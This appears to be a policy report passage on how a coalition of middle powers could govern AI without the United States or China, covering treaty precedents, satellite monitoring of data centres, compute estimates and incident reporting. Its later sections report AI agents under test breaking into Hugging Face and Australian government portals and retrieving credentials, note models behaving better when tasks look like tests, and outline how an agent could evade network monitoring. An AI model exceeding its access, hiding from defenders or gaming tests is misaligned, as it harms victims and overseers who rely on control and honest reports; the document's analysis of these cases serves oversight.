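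Coordination can even reverse the displacement that the futility argument predicts. Governments once limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they had no good way to enforce the limits. In the 1970s they instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Ports could easily check for the tanks and turn away ships without them. Once enough ports did so, shipowners everywhere had a reason to comply, and by November 2003 the agreement covered almost 97 per cent of the world's tonnage. A common test for AI models could spread the same way if enough large buyers demanded it. The comparison is imperfect because an inspector can see a ballast tank more easily than a model's hidden abilities.

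### How large a coalition can hold together

Countries are most tempted to free-ride on problems that require aggregate effort or mutual restraint. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett used a simple model to work out how many countries would still cooperate. Each country chooses whether to act, for example by cutting pollution. Acting costs that country *c* and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of *b*. Because *c* is larger than *b*, no country gains by acting alone, but all would be better off if all acted.

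Suppose *c* is 10, *b* is 3 and there are ten countries. One country acting alone gives up 10 and gets back 3. Three countries acting together get back 9 each, which is still less than the 10 each gives up. Four countries get back 12 each, so each has a net gain of 2.

A coalition of four is self-enforcing, meaning that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. If one member left, the other three would stop acting because it would no longer pay, and the country that left would end up with 0 instead of 2. A fifth country gains 12 by staying out. If it joined, it would gain 15 and pay 10, leaving it with only 5. In general, the coalition has the smallest whole number of members that is not below *c* divided by *b*, which here is 10/3, or about 3.3. (If the division comes out exactly even, a coalition of that size only breaks even, and Barrett requires one more member.)

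The four members gain 8 in total and the six outsiders gain 72, so the world gains 80. If all ten countries acted, it would gain 200. The partial agreement therefore achieves 40 per cent of the possible gain, but the split is unfair because most of the 80 goes to countries that did nothing.

Barrett's more discouraging result is that large coalitions hold together only when there is little to gain. If *b* were 1.1 instead of 3, all ten countries would join, but each would gain only 1 and the world total would be 10. His earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), was similarly pessimistic about what treaties can achieve without an outside enforcer. Near-universal membership is therefore weak evidence that a treaty is effective, and a UN text on AI that every country signs may require very little.

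The model assumes that all countries are identical, which Barrett acknowledges is untrue, and the assumption is particularly poor for AI. Norway, Kenya, Singapore and Moldova have all signed the Call, and a treaty between those four would have enough members in the example above but would not change any frontier models. These countries have no frontier developers to restrain, so they would give up almost nothing by agreeing to do so and would bring almost no benefit to others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* identifies the same imbalance, which leaves cooperation on safety dependent on a few decision-makers.

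Differences between countries can also help, because one of them may have enough at stake to act alone. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that halving American emissions of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer would bring the United States benefits worth 65 times the cost, even if no other country did the same. The US government could likewise decide that safer models are worth having for the sake of American banks and hospitals. Leicht says that Washington could regulate AI through its own institutions if it wanted to. A state outside the agreement may therefore still act, though other countries can't count on rules that it makes for its own reasons.

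### Setting a minimum number of members

A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it, so no country has to act while too few others do. In Barrett's model the natural minimum is the size of the self-enforcing coalition, which is four countries in the example. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, by Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, explains why countries that would like to free-ride still accept such a clause. In their model the countries choose the minimum themselves, and a partial coalition then forms under that rule.

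What a treaty counts toward its entry into force matters as much as the number it requires. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, needed 11 ratifications to take effect, from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A similar clause based on AI computing capacity would give the United States a veto, because on Miailhe's figures a treaty that required much more than a quarter of the total could never take effect without it. The nuclear test-ban treaty gave the same power to the states it named. A clause based only on the number of states has the opposite problem, because countries with no frontier developers could satisfy it.

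The clause need not cover the whole agreement. Duties to report incidents or answer an emergency line are useful between any two members and could start at once. Only the duties that would put a member's companies at a disadvantage need to wait until a leading state joins.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple example with invented figures illustrates how much a partial agreement could reduce the risk. Ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. Safety rules halve that chance for any developer they cover.

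| Developers under the rules | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| One | 9.1% |
| Four | 7.7% |
| All ten | 4.9% |

If each of ten developers has a 99.5 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all ten avoid it is 0.995 to the tenth power, or 95.1 per cent, which leaves a 4.9 per cent chance that at least one does not. An agreement that covers four of the ten developers achieves about two-fifths of the reduction in risk that covering all ten would.

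Displacement would have to be large to cancel this benefit. With four developers under the rules, the risk from each of the other six would have to rise by a third, from 1 per cent to about 1.33 per cent, to bring the total back to 9.6 per cent. The rules could cause such a rise if they set off a race, but a few engineers changing jobs would not be enough.

The example is too favourable to the coalition in one respect, because it treats all developers as equally dangerous. If two developers instead have a 4 per cent chance each and the other eight only 0.25 per cent each, the total is 9.7 per cent. Rules for the eight smaller developers reduce it to 8.8 per cent, while rules for the two large ones reduce it to 5.9 per cent. If the two large developers are in absent states, a coalition can include four-fifths of the world's developers and still leave most of the risk unaddressed.

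A coalition can get a better result from measures that limit damage from any source. Backup systems that keep a hospital working after a cyberattack are useful whether the attacker used an American, a Chinese or a French model. If defences halved the damage that any disaster did to the coalition's members, their expected loss would fall by half. That is slightly more than they would gain from rules covering all ten developers, and they would not need anyone else's permission. Each country also keeps most of the benefit of its own defences, so it is less tempted to free-ride.

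Defence has limits too. A country can restore a hospital's computers from a backup, but it has no similar way to recover from an engineered virus that spreads faster than vaccines, or from an AI system that nobody can shut down. In the chapter for the task force, Barrett also warns that countries facing bioterrorism are likely to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home. The risk of a disaster that no country could recover from is therefore the strongest reason to keep trying to bring in the leading states.

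### The Kyoto Protocol without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is the standard example of a treaty that failed because the United States stayed out. It required industrialised countries to keep their greenhouse gas emissions during 2008–12 an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. The United States signed it and accepted a cut of 7 per cent, but President George W. Bush announced in 2001 that he would not seek ratification.

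The remaining countries went ahead but accepted weaker terms. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains that Canada and Japan feared losing business to American competitors and insisted on generous credit for their forests before they would ratify. The treaty also needed ratification by industrialised countries with 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, only Russia could bring the total above that threshold. Russia already had emission rights far above its needs because its industry had shrunk after the Soviet collapse. The treaty required no cut from its 1990 emissions, and in 2005 they were still almost 29 per cent below that level.

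When a large country leaves an agreement, the remaining countries can demand more for staying. The futility argument doesn't account for this disadvantage of a large country's absence. If the United States ever joined an AI agreement and then left, China could expect more concessions in return for remaining, and perhaps weaker inspections.

On paper, the Kyoto Protocol succeeded. All 36 countries that took part fully in its first period met their targets, though nine needed emissions credits from other countries. Much of the group's overall reduction came from the economic collapse in eastern Europe, which happened before the treaty existed. Canada, whose emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its target, announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and faced no penalty. The main penalty for missing a target was a deeper cut in the next period, which a country could avoid by refusing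 to take on a target for that period.

The countries without limits had a much larger effect on the result. US emissions were about 16 per cent above the 1990 level in 2005 and still about 5 per cent above it in 2012, after a recession and a switch from coal to gas. China was a party but had no cap, and its carbon dioxide emissions roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2012, while world emissions rose by about half.

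The evidence on displacement is mixed. In 2007 the UN's climate panel reported that in most economic models, displacement offset between 5 and 20 per cent of each emissions cut. But in 2012 the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, using trade data for 40 countries, found that countries with Kyoto targets had cut their domestic emissions by about 7 per cent, while the emissions from producing what they consumed had not fallen, because they imported more carbon-intensive goods. Their data end in 2007, before the binding period began, and cover the years when Chinese exports were booming, so the finding is not conclusive. It is still the best evidence for the futility argument from any climate treaty.

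Kyoto did have a useful result. The EU set up its carbon market in 2005 partly to meet its Kyoto target, and by 2024 emissions from the power plants and factories it covers had fallen by about half. Many other policies and cheaper renewable energy contributed to that fall. But the members kept the system and tightened it long after the first Kyoto period ended, without needing the United States to take part.

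### The mine-ban treaty without the United States, Russia and China

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines looked less likely to succeed. Canada led the negotiations, and governments agreed on the text in Oslo in September 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. The treaty required ratification by any 40 countries and took effect in March 1999.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and about thirty of them have finished clearing their land, including Mozambique in 2015. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,300 in 2013, but had risen to more than 6,000 in 2024, partly because of wars in Ukraine, Syria and Myanmar. The number of countries that make the mines fell from about 50 to about a dozen, and open trade in them almost stopped.

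Countries outside the mine ban treaty behaved very differently. The United States had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and stopped making them in 1997. After the 1991 Gulf War it hardly used them for three decades, although it kept a stock of about three million and agreed in November 2024 to send some to Ukraine. China reported that it had ended exports and reduced its stock to fewer than five million. Russia kept an estimated 26 million and has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. Some of the American restraint came before the treaty and so wasn't caused by it, but the treaty probably made a return to open use more embarrassing.

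The Mine Ban Treaty did better than the Kyoto Protocol partly because much of its benefit is local. A cleared field in Mozambique is safe to farm even if Russia never joins the treaty, whereas a cut in European emissions does little for Europe if emissions elsewhere rise. AI measures with local benefits, such as repairing vulnerable software in a country's own hospitals, should likewise help even if the leading AI states don't take part.

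The restraint on using mines proved less durable. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty in 2025, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026, leaving just over 160 states in the treaty. All five countries border Russia, and their governments argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia was using freely. Ukraine also declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not allow suspension.

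Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, so the two governments behind the Call made opposite choices about a treaty that a hostile neighbour had never joined. An AI agreement would face the same strain if its members had to give up tools they might need against a state outside the agreement, such as models that find weaknesses in an attacker's systems. The Call includes no such requirement, and testing a model before Finnish hospitals use it does not make Finland easier to attack.

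## Monitoring AI development from outside

Monitoring from outside should lose less of its effectiveness than most other measures when a leading state stays out, because one capable country can collect the information and share it. But it achieves less than verification, which checks whether a state is keeping a commitment, because an absent state has made none. If Norway monitored a data centre in Tennessee by counting its chips, the count would amount to verification only if the United States had promised to stay below a certain number.

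*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors check that a state uses its declared AI chips as it says, and they search for undeclared chips and uses. A state outside the agreement declares nothing, so monitors can only search.

### Chip production and sales

Chips are easiest to track at the factory because so few companies make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, describes the bottlenecks in production. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need.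 An observer with production and sales records from these companies, and from chip dealers and server builders, could trace most chips to a buyer.

Obtaining sales records requires the consent of the suppliers' governments, since the records are trade secrets, but not that of the buyer's government. Of the main supplier countries, only the Netherlands was among the first signatories of the Call. The United States has considerable influence over all the supplier countries, so they might hesitate to hand over data about American customers.

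Smuggling is the obvious way to escape this kind of monitoring. AI computing capacity is usually measured in H100s, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, and the MIRI draft estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million of them into China. The wide range shows how hard smuggled chips are to count. China also makes its own AI chips, and a developer can avoid buying chips by renting them in a third country, in which case the sales records name only the chips' owner.

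### Data centres

A building full of AI chips produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually has to stand outside, on the roof or along the walls. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group uses this visible equipment to find large data centres in satellite images. Its researchers look for rows of fans, backup diesel generators and an electrical substation, then add details from building permits, company statements and sometimes drone footage.

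States photograph each other from orbit without asking permission, and the UN's 1986 principles on remote sensing do not require it. Access to detailed images is less certain. Counting a data centre's cooling fans requires images in which each pixel covers about 30 centimetres or less, which Epoch buys from suppliers such as the American company Vantor and the European company Airbus. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to American commercial images, so a coalition that wanted to watch American data centres would be wise to have a contract with Airbus. The EU's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images that are too coarse for counting fans but show cleared land and new roofs.

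A government would also need its own image analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model privately, while Epoch publishes its method without detailed instructions for reading the images.

The simplest way to hide a data centre is to keep it small. The MIRI draft rates satellite images as very useful for finding sites with the capacity of 10,000 or more H100s, of some use at 1,000 and of no use at 100, though these ratings are judgements, not test results. Design can also make a data centre harder to recognise. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. A state could also put chips in a former aluminium smelter, which already has the power lines, and monitors would have to know to look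 there.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Some of the gap is deliberate, because the group mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Most of the sites it covers are in the United States, where permits are often public. The group can also study Chinese sites, and its *AI data centers* puts Huawei's centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, one of the largest American sites.

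### Training runs

Satellite images cannot show a training run, but the run affects the site's power use. Thousands of chips work in step and pause together to exchange results, so power demand rises and falls in a regular pattern. A meter at the substation could record this pattern, but installing one requires help from the operator or the grid company, and large batteries can smooth the pattern out.

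The remaining sources of information are people and espionage, neither of which requires the host state's consent. Companies announce some training runs, employees leak others, and intelligence agencies can intercept messages or break into computers. A coalition could encourage leaks by offering asylum to employees who report dangerous work. The workforce is small enough for this to matter. The MIRI draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A developer can respond by telling fewer people what a run is for, or by dividing the work between sites.

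### Released models and a country's own networks

Evaluators can test a released model without asking the government of the country where it was built. They buy access to a commercial model or download an open-weight one, then measure how well it finds software flaws or answers questions about dangerous pathogens. A leading state can still end access to a commercial model, as the United States did in June 2026 when it cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The developer may also close the evaluators' account, because a test request for help with a weapon looks much like a real one.

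Outside tests tend to understate what AI can do. A company may use a stronger model internally for months before it sells any version, and some models behave better when a task looks like a test. Outside evaluators usually get access to an open-weight model only when the public does, too late to prevent the release. Test results are still useful to a power company that needs to know what an attacker can now attempt.

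A government can monitor its own networks without foreign consent, subject to its own privacy law. Security teams search access logs for intruders that work faster than a person could, and set up decoy servers that legitimate users have no reason to visit. An AI agent can avoid notice by slowing down, using a stolen password and connecting through rented servers in a third country. Even if defenders catch it, they can rarely tell from their logs which model it used. The company that runs a commercial model can often match an intrusion to a customer's account, so defenders depend on incident reports from abroad. If the agent uses an open-weight model on a private machine, there may be no account record to match.

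### An estimate for Colossus 2

The Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated the power capacity of its computing equipment at 946 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, only one site that the group tracks was larger by November, the 1,037-megawatt Amazon data centre in New Carlisle that serves Anthropic.

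An analyst estimates a site's power from an image by multiplying the number of cooling units by the capacity of each and allowing for heat from other equipment. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* follows the site over time. An image from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. By June 2026 the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts and the gas turbines about 900.

The 946-megawatt figure comes from a better source, SpaceX's filing for its public share offering. The filing lists at least 830 megawatts for the servers that hold the AI chips, and Epoch adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment. The cooling estimate was therefore about 10 per cent too low. That error is smaller than usual, since Epoch expects only four out of five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

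The number of chips follows from the power. Nvidia rates the two types at the site at about 1.2 and 1.4 kilowatts each, and multiplying by 1.74 accounts for the rest of the equipment. That gives between 390,000 and 450,000 chips, and the filing puts the number at 440,000. The rest of the calculation, for a training run of 100 days, looks like this:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 946 megawatts, 2.15 kilowatts per chip with its share of other equipment | 440,000 |
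| Top speed of the site | 5 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, in 8-bit arithmetic | 2.2 × 10^21 per second |
| Maximum in 100 days | 8.64 million seconds without a break | 1.9 × 10^28 operations |
| Realistic total | All chips work on one run, at 40% of top speed | 7.6 × 10^27 operations |

The total is 76 times California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The site could pass that threshold in about 32 hours. If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 and the chips run at 30 to 50 per cent of their top speed, the total lies between 4 × 10^27 and 1.3 × 10^28. Using more precise 16-bit arithmetic would halve the total.

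The most doubtful assumption is that all the chips work on one run. SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes programming tools, and images can't show how they divide the chips or whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Training and serving have become harder to tell apart even from inside, because in much of modern training a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and the attempts look like ordinary use. Epoch's figures also describe the power a site can draw, which may be more than it uses.

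For a coalition worried about misuse or loss of control, the bigger gap is in information about safety practices. Satellite images of a data center such as Colossus 2 don't show whether a company tests its model for help with biological weapons, protects the weights from theft or keeps its agents off the open internet.

For now, a developer cannot easily train a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations in a building too small for satellites to notice. By the same arithmetic, a cluster equal to 1,000 H100s, which satellites might miss, would need four years to reach that threshold. A site like Horinger, with 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, would need about 19 days if its chips ran equally efficiently.

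But the MIRI draft cites research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, the small cluster could match the same model in 54 days. Frontier development is becoming easier to see because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A coalition could therefore track the leading companies by satellite and still miss a dangerous model that someone else builds a few years later.

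### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed plan for verifying limits on AI is MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit Colossus 2 would reach in 19 minutes. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility under continuous checks. MIRI chose 16 partly because they would take two years to reach the banned level.

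A party may ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site it suspects. The executive council, at first just the United States and China, has to approve each one unanimously. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, but no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

Without either country, the text would not work as written, because nobody could give the missing inspector's approval. Other members could still use some of its provisions if they changed who carries them out.

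| Provision | Without the United States | Without China |
|---|---|---|
| Register and on-site checks of chips | Covers perhaps a quarter of world capacity | Covers most of world capacity, but no Chinese site |
| Joint approval of mid-sized training runs | Fails until members appoint other inspectors | Fails until members appoint other inspectors |
| Tracking of new chips | Partial, since Nvidia would not have to report | Mostly works, except for chips made in China |
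| Challenge inspections | Members' territory only | Members' territory only |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Works with fewer satellites and agencies | Works |
| Asylum for whistleblowers | Works | Works for those who can leave China |

If both leading states stay out, the members can still use their satellites, offer asylum and collect whatever information chip suppliers are willing to report. They can also inspect each other, but this matters little because none of them builds frontier models.

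The provision on intelligence is best suited to states outside the agreement, because it encourages members to look for dangerous AI work there and to help each other do so. The MIRI draft also repeats a related rule from Cold War arms treaties that no party may interfere with another's satellites or hide things from them. That rule would not bind a state outside the agreement, which could hide its cooling units from satellites by building a roof over them.

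Taiwan poses a separate problem because it makes most of the chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state. It never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in its own right, but it accepts international inspections of its nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for chips. If the United States did not take part, Taiwan would need another partner and would risk annoying the country it relies on for its defence.

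### Layers of verification

Baker and colleagues looked for ways to check AI rules that would work even if a government tried to cheat. They describe six layers, each of which could eventually provide evidence independently of the others:

1. security features inside the chips that record what the chips do
2. devices that intercept data passing between chips
3. sensors, such as power meters, that show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity
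4. programmes for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

The three technical layers need equipment inside the data centre, so they require the host's consent. They are also unfinished, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade them until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner. But Baker and colleagues list only national intelligence as possibly feasible for one state acting alone, and they treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers.

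Intelligence is also hard for other countries to check. In February 2003 the United States presented the UN Security Council with intelligence on Iraqi weapons that turned out to be wrong. A coalition of thirty governments would find it easier to agree on what a commercial satellite image shows, because each government can buy the image and examine it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful about verifying agreements without new technology, because physical inspections can often replace it. Inspections help a coalition verify what its own members do, but a state outside the coalition can refuse inspectors as easily as sensors.

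A coalition has one way to use the technical layers before a leading state joins. American companies run data centres in Europe, Asia and the Gulf, and monitoring there legally needs only the local government's consent. Finland or Singapore could require a trial of power sensors at such a site, though the company might then build its next data centre elsewhere. The trial would show whether the sensors work, but it would reveal little about training in Tennessee.

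### The nuclear-test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows that monitoring can work before a treaty takes effect. The treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The missing states are the United States, China, Iran, Egypt, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. But the signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, and the commission already runs most of the planned monitoring network.

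The CTBTO's network for detecting nuclear tests is planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Some stations pick up shock waves in the ground, the sea or the air, and others collect radioactive particles and gases. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 stations and 14 laboratories had been certified as meeting the technical standards at the end of 2025. Work on thirteen stations had not started. The data go to a centre in Vienna, and all 187 signatories can use them.

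AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the test ban treaty opened for signature and have carried out fewer than a dozen since, six of them in North Korea. The treaty's monitoring network detected all six. More than twenty seismic stations recorded the first, in October 2006, even though the network was far from complete, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada found traces of radioactive xenon. Very small explosions are harder to detect, and two that India announced on 13 May 1998 left no clear seismic signal.

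The missing ratifications also matter most for small tests. In late 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Inspecting a suspected site could help settle such a dispute, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. CTBTO (2025) lists the monitoring stations, on-site inspections and a formal process for clarifying doubts as parts of the same system. The stations already operate, but the full verification system will not be available without the missing ratifications.

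The whole organisation had a budget of $139.3 million for 2025, about 0.4 per cent of Epoch's estimate of the cost of building and equipping Colossus 2. Middle powers could afford something similar for AI, though they would have to keep paying for it. By the end of 2025 the signatories had paid about 84 per cent of that year's dues, down from about 95 per cent a year earlier, and they have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027. The EU expressed concern about the freeze in August and asked countries in arrears to pay, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

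The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because the absent states help to run the network. The CTBTO certified a new station in China in 2025 and worked on equipment at others in Alaska, Guam and Siberia. As signatories, the United States and China also owe contributions, which together come to roughly two-fifths of the total on the UN's scale. They host the instruments even though they have refused to be bound by the ban. The equivalent for AI would be for Washington and Beijing to let power meters in their largest data centres send readings to an international office, and neither has offered anything of the kind.

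Training runs are also harder to identify from abroad than nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion sends shock waves across borders, and seismologists can usually tell them from an earthquake's. A training run sends no signal abroad that would distinguish it from a company using a model to answer customers' questions. Detecting a nuclear explosion is also enough to show a breach of the test-ban treaty, because the treaty prohibits the explosion. Detecting a training run would reveal much less about the danger, which depends on what the model can do and how the company controls it.

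AI is easier to monitor than nuclear testing in one respect, because satellites need no station on the host's territory and data centres stay in place for years. A coalition could therefore start its own catalogue of large data centres without asking either leading state. The most useful practice to copy from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna would be its data sharing. Since 2022 the CTBTO has helped 17 countries set up or revive national centres that can analyse the measurements themselves. A similar arrangement for satellite images would let Kenya or Moldova check a claim about a data centre in Inner Mongolia without relying on another government's word.

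## Sharing reports of incidents and test results

If an AI agent escapes from a test inside a data centre, other governments find out only if the developer tells them or a victim notices. A satellite image can show how many cooling units the data centre has, but it can't show an escape. Sharing this kind of information takes more cooperation than observing from outside, but companies can provide much of that cooperation even if their own government refuses to work with the coalition.

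### What there is to share and who has it first

| Information | What it covers | Who usually has it first |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | An event in which an AI system did harm or got into outside systems | The developer or the victim |
| Near miss | An event that could have done harm but didn't, such as an attempted break-in that failed | The developer, often alone |
| Test result | How well a model finds software flaws, helps with a biological weapon or evades its controls | The developer and any evaluator it lets in |
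| Known weakness | A way around a model's safeguards, or a software flaw that a model has found | The developer or an independent researcher |
| Risk assessment | The developer's judgement of what a model could do and whether the safeguards are good enough | The developer |

Almost all information about incidents and test results starts with a developer in the United States or China. A coalition learns of it only if the developer reports to at least one member government and that government passes the report on.

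A company may withhold incident reports and test results because no law requires it to share them, because it fears fines and lawsuits, or because its own government has forbidden it to disclose them. A government may withhold a company's report because it promised the company confidentiality, or because its intelligence agencies want to use the weakness the report describes. If the United States is not in the coalition, its agencies have no duty to share information with it, but the members can still pool whatever American companies have told any of them.

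They would probably learn much less about China, where companies may need official permission to give data to a foreign authority. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* lists four companies that have disclosed cases of their agents getting into outside systems, and all four (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) are American. Chinese agents may do this less often, but it is at least as likely that nobody outside China has heard about the cases.

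### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, which it attributed to an autonomous AI agent system in a blog post no later than the following week (Geo News, *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach*, 2026). OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. It informed Hugging Face on 20 July, told the public on 21 July and released a technical report on 26 August, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026).

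OpenAI also told the European Commission about the incident before telling the public, according to Commission officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission therefore knew within about two days of OpenAI's discovery.

A coalition's reporting scheme might have helped identify the agents as OpenAI's, though it would not have helped OpenAI notice them any sooner. A victim can rarely tell from its own logs whose model was responsible. If Hugging Face had reported the attack to a common office, the office could have asked every frontier developer to check whether the agents were theirs, and OpenAI might have started looking a few days earlier. But Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American, so a US agency could have asked the same question without foreign help. A coalition without the United States would have needed both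 companies to cooperate voluntarily.

The scheme would have been more useful to other possible victims, who had to wait 36 days after OpenAI's announcement for the full account in its technical report. With a confidential interim report in July, governments could have searched their own records for similar visitors at a time when nobody in Canberra knew there was anything to find.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told reporters in July that laboratories and government evaluators needed ways to contain agents, monitor them and tell affected parties. "None exist today," she said, as quoted by Geo News. That was too harsh on disclosure here, since OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of detecting the activity, but it fairly described what happened to Australia.

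### The Australian government websites

In June an experimental OpenAI model got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI used the model internally and did not intend to release it, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The company has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. The dates below come mainly from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the exact day OpenAI discovered the incident, which the company puts in mid-August.

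| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing old training and test runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the national cyber security centre | 89 |
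| 19–20 September | The prime minister and his office learn of it | 93–94 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York | 98 |

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman early in September, about a week before the email. Marles said Altman did not mention the matter.

Three other agencies were involved. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, 44 days after the discovery. At the institute, the agents had tried and failed to get past access controls, and what they downloaded was apparently public. OpenAI may have told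 the institute last because this was a near miss.

Even if the countries that signed the Call in September had already been running a reporting scheme in June, it could not have directly shortened the first 54 days, because neither OpenAI nor Services Australia knew what OpenAI's model had done. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) quotes Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security, who saw this slow detection as the main lesson of the case. An interim report on Hugging Face might have prompted an Australian search in late July, but only if it had described the agents well enough for officials to recognise them in old logs.

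A reporting scheme would have helped most during the following 30 days. With a five-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report by 16 August. The company says it waited so it could give the agencies a detailed account at the end of its investigation. A scheme that required a short first notice and a full report later would remove that reason for delay.

Australia took another nine or ten days to get the news from a public inbox to Prime Minister Albanese. TechRadar reports that security researchers normally use this inbox to tell Services Australia about possible weaknesses, so OpenAI's choice was more reasonable than it may seem. But the agency checked the inbox only once a day. If every member had named an office to receive reports, Albanese could have known by about day 60 instead of day 93, and a standing line for urgent warnings would have been faster still.

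Little seems to have gone wrong in those extra weeks, and Albanese has called the incident minor. But the model had also retrieved login credentials, which an agency needs to replace as soon as it learns that an outsider has them. If the credentials had been a hospital's, a month's delay in reporting could have been dangerous.

Under a reporting scheme, Australia would also have known that it was not alone. Albanese learned of dozens of similar cases only after his announcement, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*. Agents had got into the websites of the US commerce department and the financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The US government therefore has a practical interest in the same reports, whatever it thinks of global governance.

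### What OpenAI and Australia changed afterwards

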